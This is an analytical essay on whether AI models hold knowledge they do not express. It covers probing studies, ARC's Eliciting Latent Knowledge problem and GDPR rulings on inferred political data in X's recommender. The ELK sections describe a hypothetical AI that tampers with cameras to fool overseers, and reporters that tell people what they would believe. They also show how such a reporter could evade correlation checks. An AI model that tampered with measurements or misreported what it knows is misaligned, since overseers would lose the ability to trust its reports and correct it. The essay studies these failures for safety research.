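On this view, the model in the ballet case tacitly knows that the user is a woman if a single state is responsible for its career advice, its guess at her name and its choice of pronoun, but not if separate associations connect ballet with nursing, with "Luna" and with "she". Researchers could test this by erasing the candidate state and checking whether all three change together while what the model says about ballet stays the same. Tonneau and colleagues found that different clues to the same gender had inconsistent effects, which counts somewhat against a single state.

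Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief. Someone who believes a food is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend or serve it to an enemy. A rat that has learned to avoid the food has a state with only that one use. A "woman" state that only made the model more likely to mention nursing would be like the rat's. It would be more like a belief if the model could combine it with any goal, such as choosing a pronoun, recommending a medical check or finding the user a women's dance class.

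An implicit belief is something a person would agree to but has never considered. Most people believe that no giraffe has been prime minister of France, although they presumably had not stored that sentence before reading it. They can work it out from other beliefs when asked, so the belief doesn't require a separate internal state. By this standard, a chatbot that would answer "a woman" if asked about the dancer's gender already believes that the dancer is a woman, even if nothing in its activations represents her gender while it recommends nursing.

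That makes implicit belief a poor test of whether the model has inferred something. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes having a belief from merely being disposed to form one, and a model that works out the answer only when asked merely has the disposition. Tacit knowledge is closer to internal inference, because it requires an internal state but no willingness to agree with the statement. A model trained to deny that it knows the user's gender, like the one Cywiński and colleagues built, can tacitly know the gender and still reject a statement of it.

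### Facts a model recognises but never produces

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid most of these philosophical questions by defining knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For each question, they form every pair of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer, and count how often a score based on the model puts the correct one higher:

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs).

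An external score ranks answers using only the probabilities the model gives to words, either when it answers the question or when it judges whether a proposed answer is correct. An internal score can use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers better than every external score does.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Two answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. When answers were scored by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would write them, the correct answer scored higher in three pairs. When they were scored by the model's own judgements of whether each was correct, it scored higher in five. A linear probe on the model's activations ranked all eight pairs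 correctly, although the model hadn't written "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. This is a relative gap, such as 0.7 compared with 0.5, so it doesn't mean that 40% of the models' knowledge is hidden. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and only 14% for Llama. A smaller test on Qwen3 32B, a larger model, found a gap of 12.5%.

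For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The probe couldn't have learned these facts from its training, because the people and companies in the training questions didn't appear in the test questions. It had to learn something more general about how the model represents correct and incorrect answers.

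This is good evidence that the models' activations carry information about facts that the models don't express. Whether it shows knowledge depends on whether recognising an answer is enough. Somebody who can't name a song's composer but picks the right name from a list knows something, though less than somebody who can name the composer unaided. The probe also learned from labelled examples, while the model judged answers without such training, which may explain part of the gap.

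Ranking a correct answer above the wrong ones also takes less than believing it. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% probability of being correct and "Volvo" only 8%. Every wrong answer scored lower, so this qualifies as perfect knowledge under K. But someone who thought each correct answer was more likely wrong than right wouldn't ordinarily believe either of them. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

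### Does the model know the figure, or does the regression?

The hardest case is a Bank of England study, *Revealing economic facts*. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave language models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared the number the model wrote with an estimate from a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. They trained the regression on the model's activations at the last token. In their main tests, they used all 4,096 activations at layer 25 of Llama 3 8B.

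For common statistics such as population, the model's written answers were at least as good as the regression's estimates. For rarer ones, such as the proportion of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the regression ranked US counties much more accurately, and the model's written answers clustered on a few values. A model tuned to reason in writing did better than a comparable one without that tuning, but still worse than the regression. The researchers tested the regression on counties in states absent from its training data, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. A few dozen labelled examples were often enough to train it.

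It isn't clear that the model knows the figures, although the paper's subtitle is *LLMs know more than they say*. The model's activations may represent that a county is poor, rural and in the South. The regression then learns from real mortgage data how such characteristics correlate with late payment. A regression on satellite photographs could estimate a county's income in the same way without anyone concluding that the photographs know it.

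A comparison by Buckmann and colleagues supports this explanation. They also trained regressions on activations from a prompt that gave only a name and a year. For most variables about US companies, these regressions did as well as those trained on prompts that named the statistic. The model is very unlikely to have been estimating a company's total assets in particular when the prompt didn't mention them. In the regional data, however, naming the statistic improved the estimates, so the model may have retrieved or computed something more specific there.

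In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues' probe learned to recognise correct answers in general, and nothing in its training data could have taught it who makes the B58. The mortgage regression, by contrast, learned the very relationship it was supposed to reveal. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's gender probe is safer evidence than the regression because, like the *Inside-Out* probe, it was not trained on the relationship in question; it learned only from users who stated their gender. A probe trained on dancers labelled by gender would have the same problem as the mortgage regression.

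Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions support the same conclusion. The regression's estimates are fairly accurate, but each statistic needs its own regression, and there is no evidence that the model uses the estimates. A direct test would push the activations along the regression's direction for overdue mortgages and check whether the model writes a higher figure. If the figure rose and the model's answers about bank losses and house repossessions in the county also changed, we would have good reason to say that the model itself had an estimate.

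Buckmann and colleagues' best evidence that the model has some grasp of the figures comes from a version of their method that uses no real data on the target statistic. They trained a regression on real data for other statistics and on the model's written estimates of the target. The regression's estimates were more accurate than the written ones. In this version, the model's answers help supply the connection between a county's characteristics and its overdue mortgages, and the regression mainly averages out their errors. The model knows roughly which kinds of county have more overdue mortgages, even though it doesn't know the figure for any one of them.

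## How work on eliciting latent knowledge decides what a model knows

The Bank of England's researchers could check their regression against published figures, but developers of more capable systems will sometimes want answers that nobody can check, such as whether a complicated plan that looks safe really is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report facts it knows but doesn't output. To judge any proposed method, they have to decide whether a model "knew" a better answer than the one it gave.

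### The SmartVault

Their example is the SmartVault, a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many mechanisms, and people watch through a camera. The system's core is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage scores best.

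Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a recording of the diamond in place. The predicted footage would look perfect, so the system might choose that sequence. More cameras would help only until the system found actions that fooled them too.

Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A reporter can help only if that state contains the answer. They argue that it does, because the predictor correctly predicted the result of a complicated sequence of actions. Without knowing about the tampering, it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show once the camera stopped showing the room.

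In this argument, successful prediction is the evidence of knowledge, before anyone has trained a probe or changed an activation. The argument therefore depends on whether the predictor could have got the picture right without that knowledge.

### Could a shortcut predict the picture?

One correct prediction is weak evidence. A predictor that had learned only that the diamond is nearly always there would still correctly predict that the tampered footage shows a diamond. A contrasting case can rule this out, such as one where the thief takes the diamond without touching the camera and the footage shows an empty pedestal. A predictor that predicts the footage correctly for both thefts must be responding to something that distinguishes them.

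The predictor might still have inferred something short of tampering. Perhaps it has learned that when the actions include repeated access to a certain memory address, the later frames repeat the earlier ones. It could then predict the right picture without representing that the camera no longer shows the room. Testing further cases would also help here, such as whether it predicts what a second camera will show, or what will appear after someone restarts the first one. The more of these consequences it predicts correctly, the less plausible it is that it has a separate rule for each.

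The predictor could also know about the tampering without knowing about the theft. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first makes the camera show the diamond permanently and then steals it only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the predictor can work out the footage without working out whether the robber steals the diamond. They use this case to criticise a training method, but it also limits their own argument. Accurate predictions are evidence that the predictor has worked out whatever affects the footage, and a perfectly hidden theft doesn't affect it.

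The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since questioned the premise itself. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, it considers whether two mechanisms could lead to the same prediction without any efficient way to tell them apart. The main example comes from number theory. If *n* is prime, then *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, for any *a* that isn't a multiple of *n*. A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, behave the same way for every *a* that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A program that only computes remainders will correctly predict that both 7 and 561 pass this test, but the remainders don't show which is prime.

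Mathematicians have efficient ways to recognise primes, so a separate program could tell the two apart. If there were no efficient test for sensor tampering, no reporter could learn to detect it, however well its developers designed the training. ARC hopes that tampering always involves a recognisably different mechanism, but it hasn't shown this.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

Even if the predictor represents the tampering, it is difficult to train a reporter to say so, because people can only label cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets to explain the difficulty. A Bayes net is a set of variables, each with probabilities that depend on the variables that directly affect it. They assume that the predictor and people reason with different Bayes nets. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each position in space, while people might have a single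 variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad".

A reporter could answer questions in two ways. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It searches the positions for the diamond and sets the human variable to match. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and it gives that answer even if that conclusion is wrong.

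The training cases come from a weak AI system operating the vault, whose attempts at tampering are obvious to people. The two reporters then answer the question "Is the diamond there?" as follows:

| What happens | In training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in full view | Yes | No | No |
| Theft with clumsy tampering | Yes | No | No |
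| Theft with undetectable tampering | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters fit the training data perfectly, so their accuracy on it can't show which one the developers have. If a labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator doesn't, so training favours the wrong reporter. Language models start out with a version of this problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that people often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text isn't always the true one.

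Christiano and colleagues look for a better training method by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a possible predictor for which the method would still produce a bad reporter. These are some of the rounds:

| Change to the training | Why it should favour the direct translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| One person operates the vault to fool another, then labels the result | The operator knows what really happened | It simulates a person who checks for every trick a human could think of |
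| Penalise complicated reporters | A translator needs only a dictionary, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, the dictionary is longer than the model |
| Penalise slow reporters | The predictor has already worked out what happened | Simulating a person may still be quicker than searching a huge predictor |
| Penalise reading the predictor's last steps | The predictor works out the theft before the footage | It may work out what people will believe earlier still |

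Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network consists of a single tidy Bayes net, but they reply that a method should work however the predictor reasons, and that it might reason this way. That is a good reply if the aim is a guarantee, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

The distinction also applies to probes. A gender probe trained on users who stated their gender could in principle learn to compute what a reader of the message would assume instead of what the model represents. For the ballet dancer, a reader would assume "woman" and the model probably represents "woman", so the probe's answer doesn't show which of the two it tracks. A case where the two differ would be a better test, such as a model that keeps treating a user as a woman after he has said that he is a man.

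### A standard in place of a definition

Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave "knowledge" undefined, and count it as an advantage of their approach that it avoids "thorny philosophical questions about the nature of knowledge". They instead set a requirement on answers in an appendix called "Self-contained problem statement". They start from a model trained in the ordinary way and want a version that can also answer questions, takes about as many resources to train and run, and performs about as well at its original task. Each answer this version gives must be one that it "does not unambiguously 'know' is worse than another answer".

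This wording is weaker than a requirement that answers be true. A model that has no idea where the diamond is can give any answer without failing. It fails only if it clearly knew its answer was wrong, so borderline cases of knowledge don't count against it.

To recognise the clear cases, the appendix lists seven features that together strongly suggest knowledge. Suppose a thief has tampered with the camera and taken the diamond, the model predicts footage of a diamond, and its reporter says that nobody has touched the camera. The features are then:

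- The question is about something definite in the world, namely whether anyone tampered with the camera.
- The reporter's answer, "no", is very different from the better answer, "yes".
- Tampering has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands how people talk about tampering, and would answer correctly in cases that people could judge for themselves.
- Tampering matters to the model's training objective, because the best prediction depends on it.
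- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks tampering, and this correlation makes its predictions more accurate.
- In this case in particular, the same feature makes the prediction fit the real world much better than a world where "no" would be the right answer.

The sixth item combines decodability with causal use, and the seventh requires causal use on the input in question. Unlike Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief, the list doesn't require coherence, such as correct handling of "not". It also doesn't require that the model be able to report the fact, since failure to report is what ELK is meant to solve.

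The seventh feature is easy to apply to tampering but harder to apply to whether the diamond is still there. If the thief had taken the diamond and left the camera alone, the footage would have shown an empty pedestal and the prediction would have been wrong. But a perfectly hidden theft produces the same footage as no theft, so the prediction fits both cases equally well. The standard therefore supports "the model knows about the tampering" more firmly than "the model knows the diamond is gone", although the vault's owner cares about the second.

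By this standard, the chatbot in the ballet case probably doesn't know the dancer's gender. Tracking gender helps a language model predict text, for example by making the right pronoun more likely. But nursing isn't a better suggestion if the dancer is a woman, unless training rewarded stereotyped advice. Ballet is also only evidence of gender, so the model could clearly know at most that the dancer is likely to be a woman.

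Christiano and colleagues don't claim that the seven features are necessary for knowledge, and they have no general way to test for them. People still have to make the final judgement. They find this acceptable for now because every method they have examined fails in cases where the right judgement seems obvious. Their standard is useful for rejecting methods, but it would be much less useful for confirming that one works.

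### A predictor with no variable for a glider

One of their examples is precise enough to test what the standard implies. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

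Christiano and colleagues imagine people who live in this world and see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. From changes in these totals, they infer that there are several kinds of objects, including gliders, which add five to a block's total and move diagonally. The predictor keeps a probability for each possible history of the whole grid, discards histories that conflict with the observed totals, and uses the rest to predict future totals. It doesn't use concepts such as gliders.

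The direct translator checks for a glider at a given place and time by looking up the glider's cell pattern and adding the probabilities of the histories that contain it there. If three histories remain, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the first two contain the pattern, it answers 80%. The human simulator uses only the block totals in each history to predict what people would infer. If the totals in all three histories look like a glider's, it answers close to 100%.

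If every remaining history contains the glider, does the predictor know that the glider is there, even though it has no variable for gliders? Christiano and colleagues treat the translator's "yes" as the intended answer. There is a good case for this, because a glider is just five live cells in the right arrangement, and the predictor derives everything the glider will do from those cells. Deleting them inside the predictor would change its predictions just as removing the glider would change the world. But the predictor applies the same rule to every cell, and only the translator groups those five together.

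That grouping takes very little work for a glider, so it seems fair to credit the predictor with knowledge. The case for doing so weakens as the translation gets harder. The translator has to store an object's entire cell pattern, so its complexity grows in proportion to the object's size, while the complexity of the human model grows more slowly. For large enough objects, translating the predictor's state is therefore more complicated than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues discuss this as an obstacle to training, but it also bears on whether the predictor knew anything about the object. If knowledge is measured by usable information, the predictor would get little or no credit for a state that takes enormous work to translate. Similarly, few people would say that a perfect simulation of every atom in a city knows who is in love with whom, even though its state would determine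 the answer.

The standard also describes what a model knows in human terms, which can be awkward when those terms are wrong. In another example, an AI system understands that viruses cause flu, while its developers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the system to say that miasma was present, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If someone had poisoned the guests, it should say that there was no miasma. They leave such cases out of the standard because the human concept is too vague for a definite answer.

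### Using correlations to expose a human simulator

Although a single answer from a human simulator can look entirely reasonable, its answers across many cases may not, because it uses the predictor's model for the footage and the human model for everything else. Christiano and colleagues give a worked example.

A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across a range of action sequences, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that it looks as if nothing happened. Some of these sequences share a property X, such as repeatedly accessing one part of the computer's memory. The predictor knows that X raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People can see X but don't understand it, so they still put that chance at 1%.

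When X is present, the predictor expects the diamond to look safe about 50% of the time. The human simulator accepts this figure, since it comes from the predicted footage. It then reasons as a person would about the cases where the diamond looks safe. To a person, tampering and a successful defence were equally unlikely beforehand, so each now has a probability of about one half. Half of 50% is 25%, which gives these results:

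| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | about 0.25% | about 6% |

Christiano and colleagues give the human simulator's figure for both events as 0.5% of the cases where the diamond looks safe, or 0.25% of all cases. With either figure, the two events occur together far less often than they would if they were independent. Either event is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe, so a person who has accepted one explanation has no reason to add the other.

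Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers show this pattern. The main advantage of this check is that nobody needs to know what happened in any particular case, though developers do have to work out which correlations are suspicious. A bad reporter could also learn to adjust its answers to remove those correlations. It would have to identify where people's expectations about the footage are wrong, which could mean running the whole predictor many times. But Christiano and colleagues note that a model only twice the size of the human model might be enough to find those errors. In that case, if the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, cheating would still take less computation than translating honestly.

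### Which representation, and whose inference?

Ruling out human simulators wouldn't make a reporter trustworthy. A good predictor of burglaries has to represent what the thief believes, what the guard believes and perhaps what a very careful observer would believe. The careful observer might agree with the predictor in every case that people can label. A reporter trained on those cases could learn to read the observer's beliefs, and it would go wrong only where the observer and the predictor differ. Similarly, if the predictor combined estimates from several specialised parts, a reporter might read just one part that happened to be right throughout training.

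Changing an internal state can help show whether it represents the thief's belief or the predictor's own. If it represents the thief's belief, changing it should change the prediction of what the thief will do. If it represents the predictor's own belief, changing it should also change the prediction of what will happen in the vault. This test is much harder if the model stores both kinds of belief in the same form, as some language models seem to do with a character's beliefs and the facts of a story.

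The other difficulty is that a reporter has to interpret the predictor's representations. Suppose the predictor represents the thief beside the pedestal at 9:00 and in the street with the diamond at 9:05, but has no variable for the theft. If the reporter outputs "he stole it", that is a small and legitimate inference. Suppose instead that the predictor represents only that the thief entered the building. If the reporter outputs "he stole it" because burglaries usually end that way, it has made up the answer, even if the answer is true.

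There is no sharp line between these two cases, and the mortgage regression falls somewhere between them. Christiano and colleagues have a related worry about interpretability research, which is that if a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internal state, the structure researchers hope to find can easily come from the reporter instead of the network. Sutter and colleagues later proved a version of this for unrestricted alignments between algorithms and networks. As with activation oracles, researchers could edit the predictor's state, for example so that it represents the thief leaving empty-handed, and check whether the reporter's answer changes.

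### Why information isn't enough

Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, looks for a physical definition of knowledge by asking what it means for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed physical system. He considers several definitions, including mutual information, and finds counterexamples to each.

In his example, a computer in a shipping container uses a camera to find an object and stores its position. The mutual information between the computer's memory and the object's position rises, as it should. But light from the object also strikes the computer's case and alters it very slightly. Over time, the case could accumulate a lot of information about the object's position, though nobody would say the case knows where the object is.

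The example may overstate how much information the case holds. Light from everything else in the container also strikes it, so the traces may reveal little to an observer who doesn't know about that other light. An observer who did know about it could learn the object's position from the case, but that wouldn't mean the case knew it.

Flint's other counterexample is self-knowledge. The mutual information between any object and itself is as high as it can be, so by that measure a rock would know everything about itself. He concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but must also be useful and accessible. He then tried measuring the information that a system's high-level digital states carry about its low-level physical ones, which he thought would solve the rock problem. A reader replied that the low-level state determines the high-level one, so the measure is just the entropy of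 the high-level state. Flint conceded the point in the discussion of *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*.

*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* argues that defining knowledge by the actions it produces doesn't work either. An accurate map that burns before anyone reads it never guides an action, but the people who drew it still recorded something they knew.

ARC's list of features handles the computer example well. Nothing the computer does depends on the marks on its case, so the sixth feature is missing. The list also allows a model to know something it never mentions, because the relevant state only has to improve the model's predictions, and the model doesn't have to act on what it knows immediately.

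### Models trained to err on cue

The SmartVault is imaginary, so researchers have had to build simpler situations in which a model's output and its internal state disagree. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, an early attempt to find the truth in a model's activations without labels. Cywiński and colleagues later trained models to keep secrets.

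In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created 12 datasets to train models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which reproduces the experiment, explains that researchers can train a linear probe only on prompts without "Bob" and then test whether it finds the correct answer in prompts with "Bob".

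The probes usually recovered the correct answer on untruthful prompts, particularly in the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful prompts each probe closed, and the best method closed 89%. If a model's own answers had an AUC of 0.95 on ordinary prompts and 0.35 on prompts with "Bob", a probe that closed 89% of the gap would reach about 0.88 on the "Bob" prompts. When the test questions were harder than the training questions, the same method closed 75%. The second figure matters more for ELK, whose purpose is to get answers to questions that people can't label.

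These results are good evidence that a model can carry the right answer while giving a wrong one. They don't show whether the model uses the right answer to compute the wrong one. It probably would if the error came from, say, adding one to the correct sum, and researchers could check by changing the sum inside the model. The experiment also tests only part of the SmartVault problem. The researchers knew the true answers and trained their probes on them, so training didn't favor probes that predicted what a mistaken person would say.

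Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that looked for unusual internal processing, and it flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUC of 0.95. But the errors occurred exactly when "Bob" appeared, so a detector that responded only to the name would have done at least as well.

*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* is closer to the SmartVault case. A model predicts several measurements of an outcome, and tampering can make the measurements look good when the outcome is bad. Researchers train a probe on trusted cases without tampering and on cases where disagreement between the measurements reveals that only some were tampered with. They then test it on cases where tampering made every measurement look good. The probe sometimes recognises these cases. A probe that had only learned to detect disagreement would fail, because the measurements in these cases agree. A reporter for the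 SmartVault would have to generalise in the same way, from obvious tampering to undetectable tampering.

### Where the programme stands

Christiano initially thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works in every case. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, although most proposals explored approaches it had already considered.

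The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes asking whether the diamond appears in the predicted footage for the normal reason. Normally it appears at 10:01 because it was there at 10:00 and diamonds stay where they are. Researchers would look for the part of the predictor's computation that explains this regularity, and raise an alarm whenever that part doesn't account for a predicted diamond. They wouldn't have to identify the tampering or decide what the predictor knows.

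The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives a simple example. Two sensors, A and B, each fire on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, a particular pattern of A followed by B would occur on 0.0001% of steps. It occurs on 0.01%, a hundred times as often, because gliders travel from one sensor to the other. Anyone who explains the excess has found the gliders without needing to define a glider. Occasionally, two unrelated bursts of activity set off the sensors in the same order, producing identical readings for a different reason, as with a tampered camera.

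This idea has proved hard to make exact. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes its writer's earlier struggle to think of concrete experiments for ELK. During 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more specific goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. Its researchers now try to estimate a network's behaviour by analysing its weights, without assuming that untested inputs will resemble tested ones. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of them writes that anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

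Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its work as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network to behave that way, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

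## When the law treats an internal inference as processing of personal data

Regulators can't leave borderline cases undecided the way the Alignment Research Center does, because a person who complains about a company is entitled to a decision. In data protection law, they decide whether a company processed information about a person and whether that information is of a protected kind, and they rarely have to decide what a model believes or knows. The criteria for both decisions vary between laws.

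The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Processing is any operation on such data, including storing or using it, with no minimum duration. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, the Court of Justice of the EU held that opinions and assessments are personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. A chatbot's internal state representing "this user is a woman" seems to fit these definitions, even if it lasts only a fraction of a second, if the company can link the conversation to the user.

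Companies may process ordinary personal data on several grounds, including their own legitimate interests, but Article 9 prohibits processing certain sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender isn't on the list, so the ballet case falls outside Article 9 unless the model also represents another trait that is, such as the dancer's ethnicity. X's recommender is a better test because it contains a direction that tracks political opinions.

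### The political direction in X's recommender

X suggests accounts in a box headed "Who to follow". According to X's own technical papers, the system behind it gives every user a position in a 256-dimensional space, called an embedding. To decide whether to suggest account *t* to user *s*, it computes

score = (φ_s + φ_r) · φ_t,

where φ_s and φ_t are the two positions and φ_r is a vector that all recommendations share. Suppose there were only two dimensions, politics and football, and φ_r were zero. A left-wing football fan at (−0.8, 0.5) would score 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82 with a left-wing account at (−0.9, 0.2), and −0.72 + 0.30 = −0.42 with a right-wing football account at (0.9, 0.6). Without the political dimension, the scores would be 0.10 and 0.30, and the football account would come first.

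X doesn't publish the positions, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) reconstructed them in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers in France used a browser extension that recorded more than 2.5 million "Who to follow" recommendations. The researchers also collected the follow links among the 26,509 accounts they studied, then searched for the positions that best reproduced both the recommendations and the follow links.

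An existing dataset contains left–right positions for 8,249 of these accounts, estimated from the members of parliament each user follows. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a direction in the embedding that correlates with these positions at 0.887. The best directions for age and gender reached only 0.562 and 0.384. Users' positions along this political direction correlated only weakly with their positions along the other two, so the political direction isn't just a proxy for age or gender.

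Overfitting explains very little of the 0.887 correlation, although the researchers do not report a correlation for users left out of the fit. With random data, fitting 256 adjustable weights to 8,249 users would give a correlation of about √(256/8,248), or 0.18. The researchers' test with shuffled scores is consistent with this, because the correlation exceeded 0.194 only 1% of the time. A standard correction for the number of weights lowers 0.887 to about 0.883.

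The main limitation is that the embedding is a reconstruction. On recommendations held back from the fit, it distinguished the accounts X had recommended from other accounts followed by people the user follows with an AUC of 0.700. Simple rules, such as suggesting the candidate with the most followers, did worse than chance. The reconstruction therefore captures something about X's system but does not closely reproduce it.

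It also depends heavily on follow links, which outnumbered distinct recommendations by about 40 to 1. Each recommendation had 1.67 times the weight of a follow link, but follow links made up about 96% of the total weight. The left–right scores also come from follow links. The correlation of 0.887 therefore mostly shows that French users' follow links reveal their politics, and that an embedding built to X's design captures this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reply that if a system can learn politics from some of X's inputs, the full system can too. That is a good argument about what X's recommender can learn, but it doesn't establish how strongly X's actual embedding encodes politics.

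To test whether the political information affects recommendations, they removed it with an iterative projection like the one in *Amnesic Probing*. They computed 50 recommendations for each user with the original positions and 50 with the edited ones. The left–right spread of the suggested accounts was nearly half a standard deviation higher with the edited positions (*d* = 0.477). The topics those accounts posted about hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.948 on a scale where 1 means identical.

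These recommendations came from the reconstruction, and nobody's suggestions on X changed. The best evidence about X itself is that the edited positions were 20.6% less informative about which recommendations X had served. If X's recommendations had nothing to do with politics, removing political information should have made little difference. The edit may also have removed other useful information, and the main paper reports no comparison with random directions. But removing left–right leaning changed the set of suggested accounts more than removing any other attribute the researchers tested. This is reasonable, though indirect, evidence that X's recommendations depended on information that reveals users' politics.

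### Data that reveal a protected trait

Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions, and the Court of Justice has read that word broadly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A reader who sees both names can usually infer the official's sexual orientation. The Court held that this was enough, extending the article to information that emerges through "an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing", a passage Bouchaud and Ramaciotti quote in their legal analysis.

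The commission didn't have to make the deduction itself. The ruling is therefore closest to decodability, with a reader who has ordinary background knowledge as the decoder. Xu and colleagues' definition of usable information requires a specified family of decoders, but the Court hasn't said how skilled the decoder may be. When the question is whether someone can be *identified*, the GDPR's preamble counts only means "reasonably likely to be used". Article 9 has no matching phrase for revealing a trait. With enough labelled users, a regression could probably extract some political information from people's taste in music.

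Case C-252/21 (2023) arose after the German competition authority objected to Meta combining Facebook accounts with records of users' visits to other websites and apps. A visit to a political party's site or a gay dating app can reveal a protected trait. The Court held that the prohibition in Article 9 of the GDPR applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A recommender that infers a user's politics could therefore fall under Article 9 even if the inference is wrong or its engineers never intended it to make one.

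The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, quotes a rule about mixed data from the same judgment in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). If a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and can't separate them at that point, the prohibition covers the whole set unless an exception applies. An embedding is an extreme case of mixing, because a user's politics may affect all 256 numbers. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti separated most of the political information from the rest, at least in their reconstruction. The Court's rule also concerns data at the time of collection, so applying it to an embedding would mean extending it.

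In Case C-21/23 (2024), a German pharmacist sued a competitor for selling medicines on Amazon without customers' explicit consent to the processing of their health data. The medicines were available only from pharmacies but needed no prescription, and a customer might have been buying them for someone else. The Court's Advocate General, who advises it before judgment, thought the link to the customer's health was too uncertain. The Court disagreed and held that the order details were health data even if the medicines were only probably for the customer, but it didn't say how probable this has to be.

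Together, these rulings make it likely that a user's position in X's embedding is special category data. X could argue that follow links are public and that Article 9 exempts data a person has "manifestly made public". But the EDPB notes that the Court requires the person to have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Journalists follow politicians from every party, and a user who follows several conservatives has not obviously announced an opinion. If follow links are enough to place a user on a left–right scale, the list of links also probably reveals political opinions by itself, even before X computes an embedding.

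### Profiling requires an evaluation

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to predict their preferences, interests or behaviour. Because this definition depends on what a company does with the data, it is much closer to causal use. If X's embedding contained a political direction that affected nothing, Article 9 might still cover it, but it would be hard to say that X was using it to evaluate anyone.

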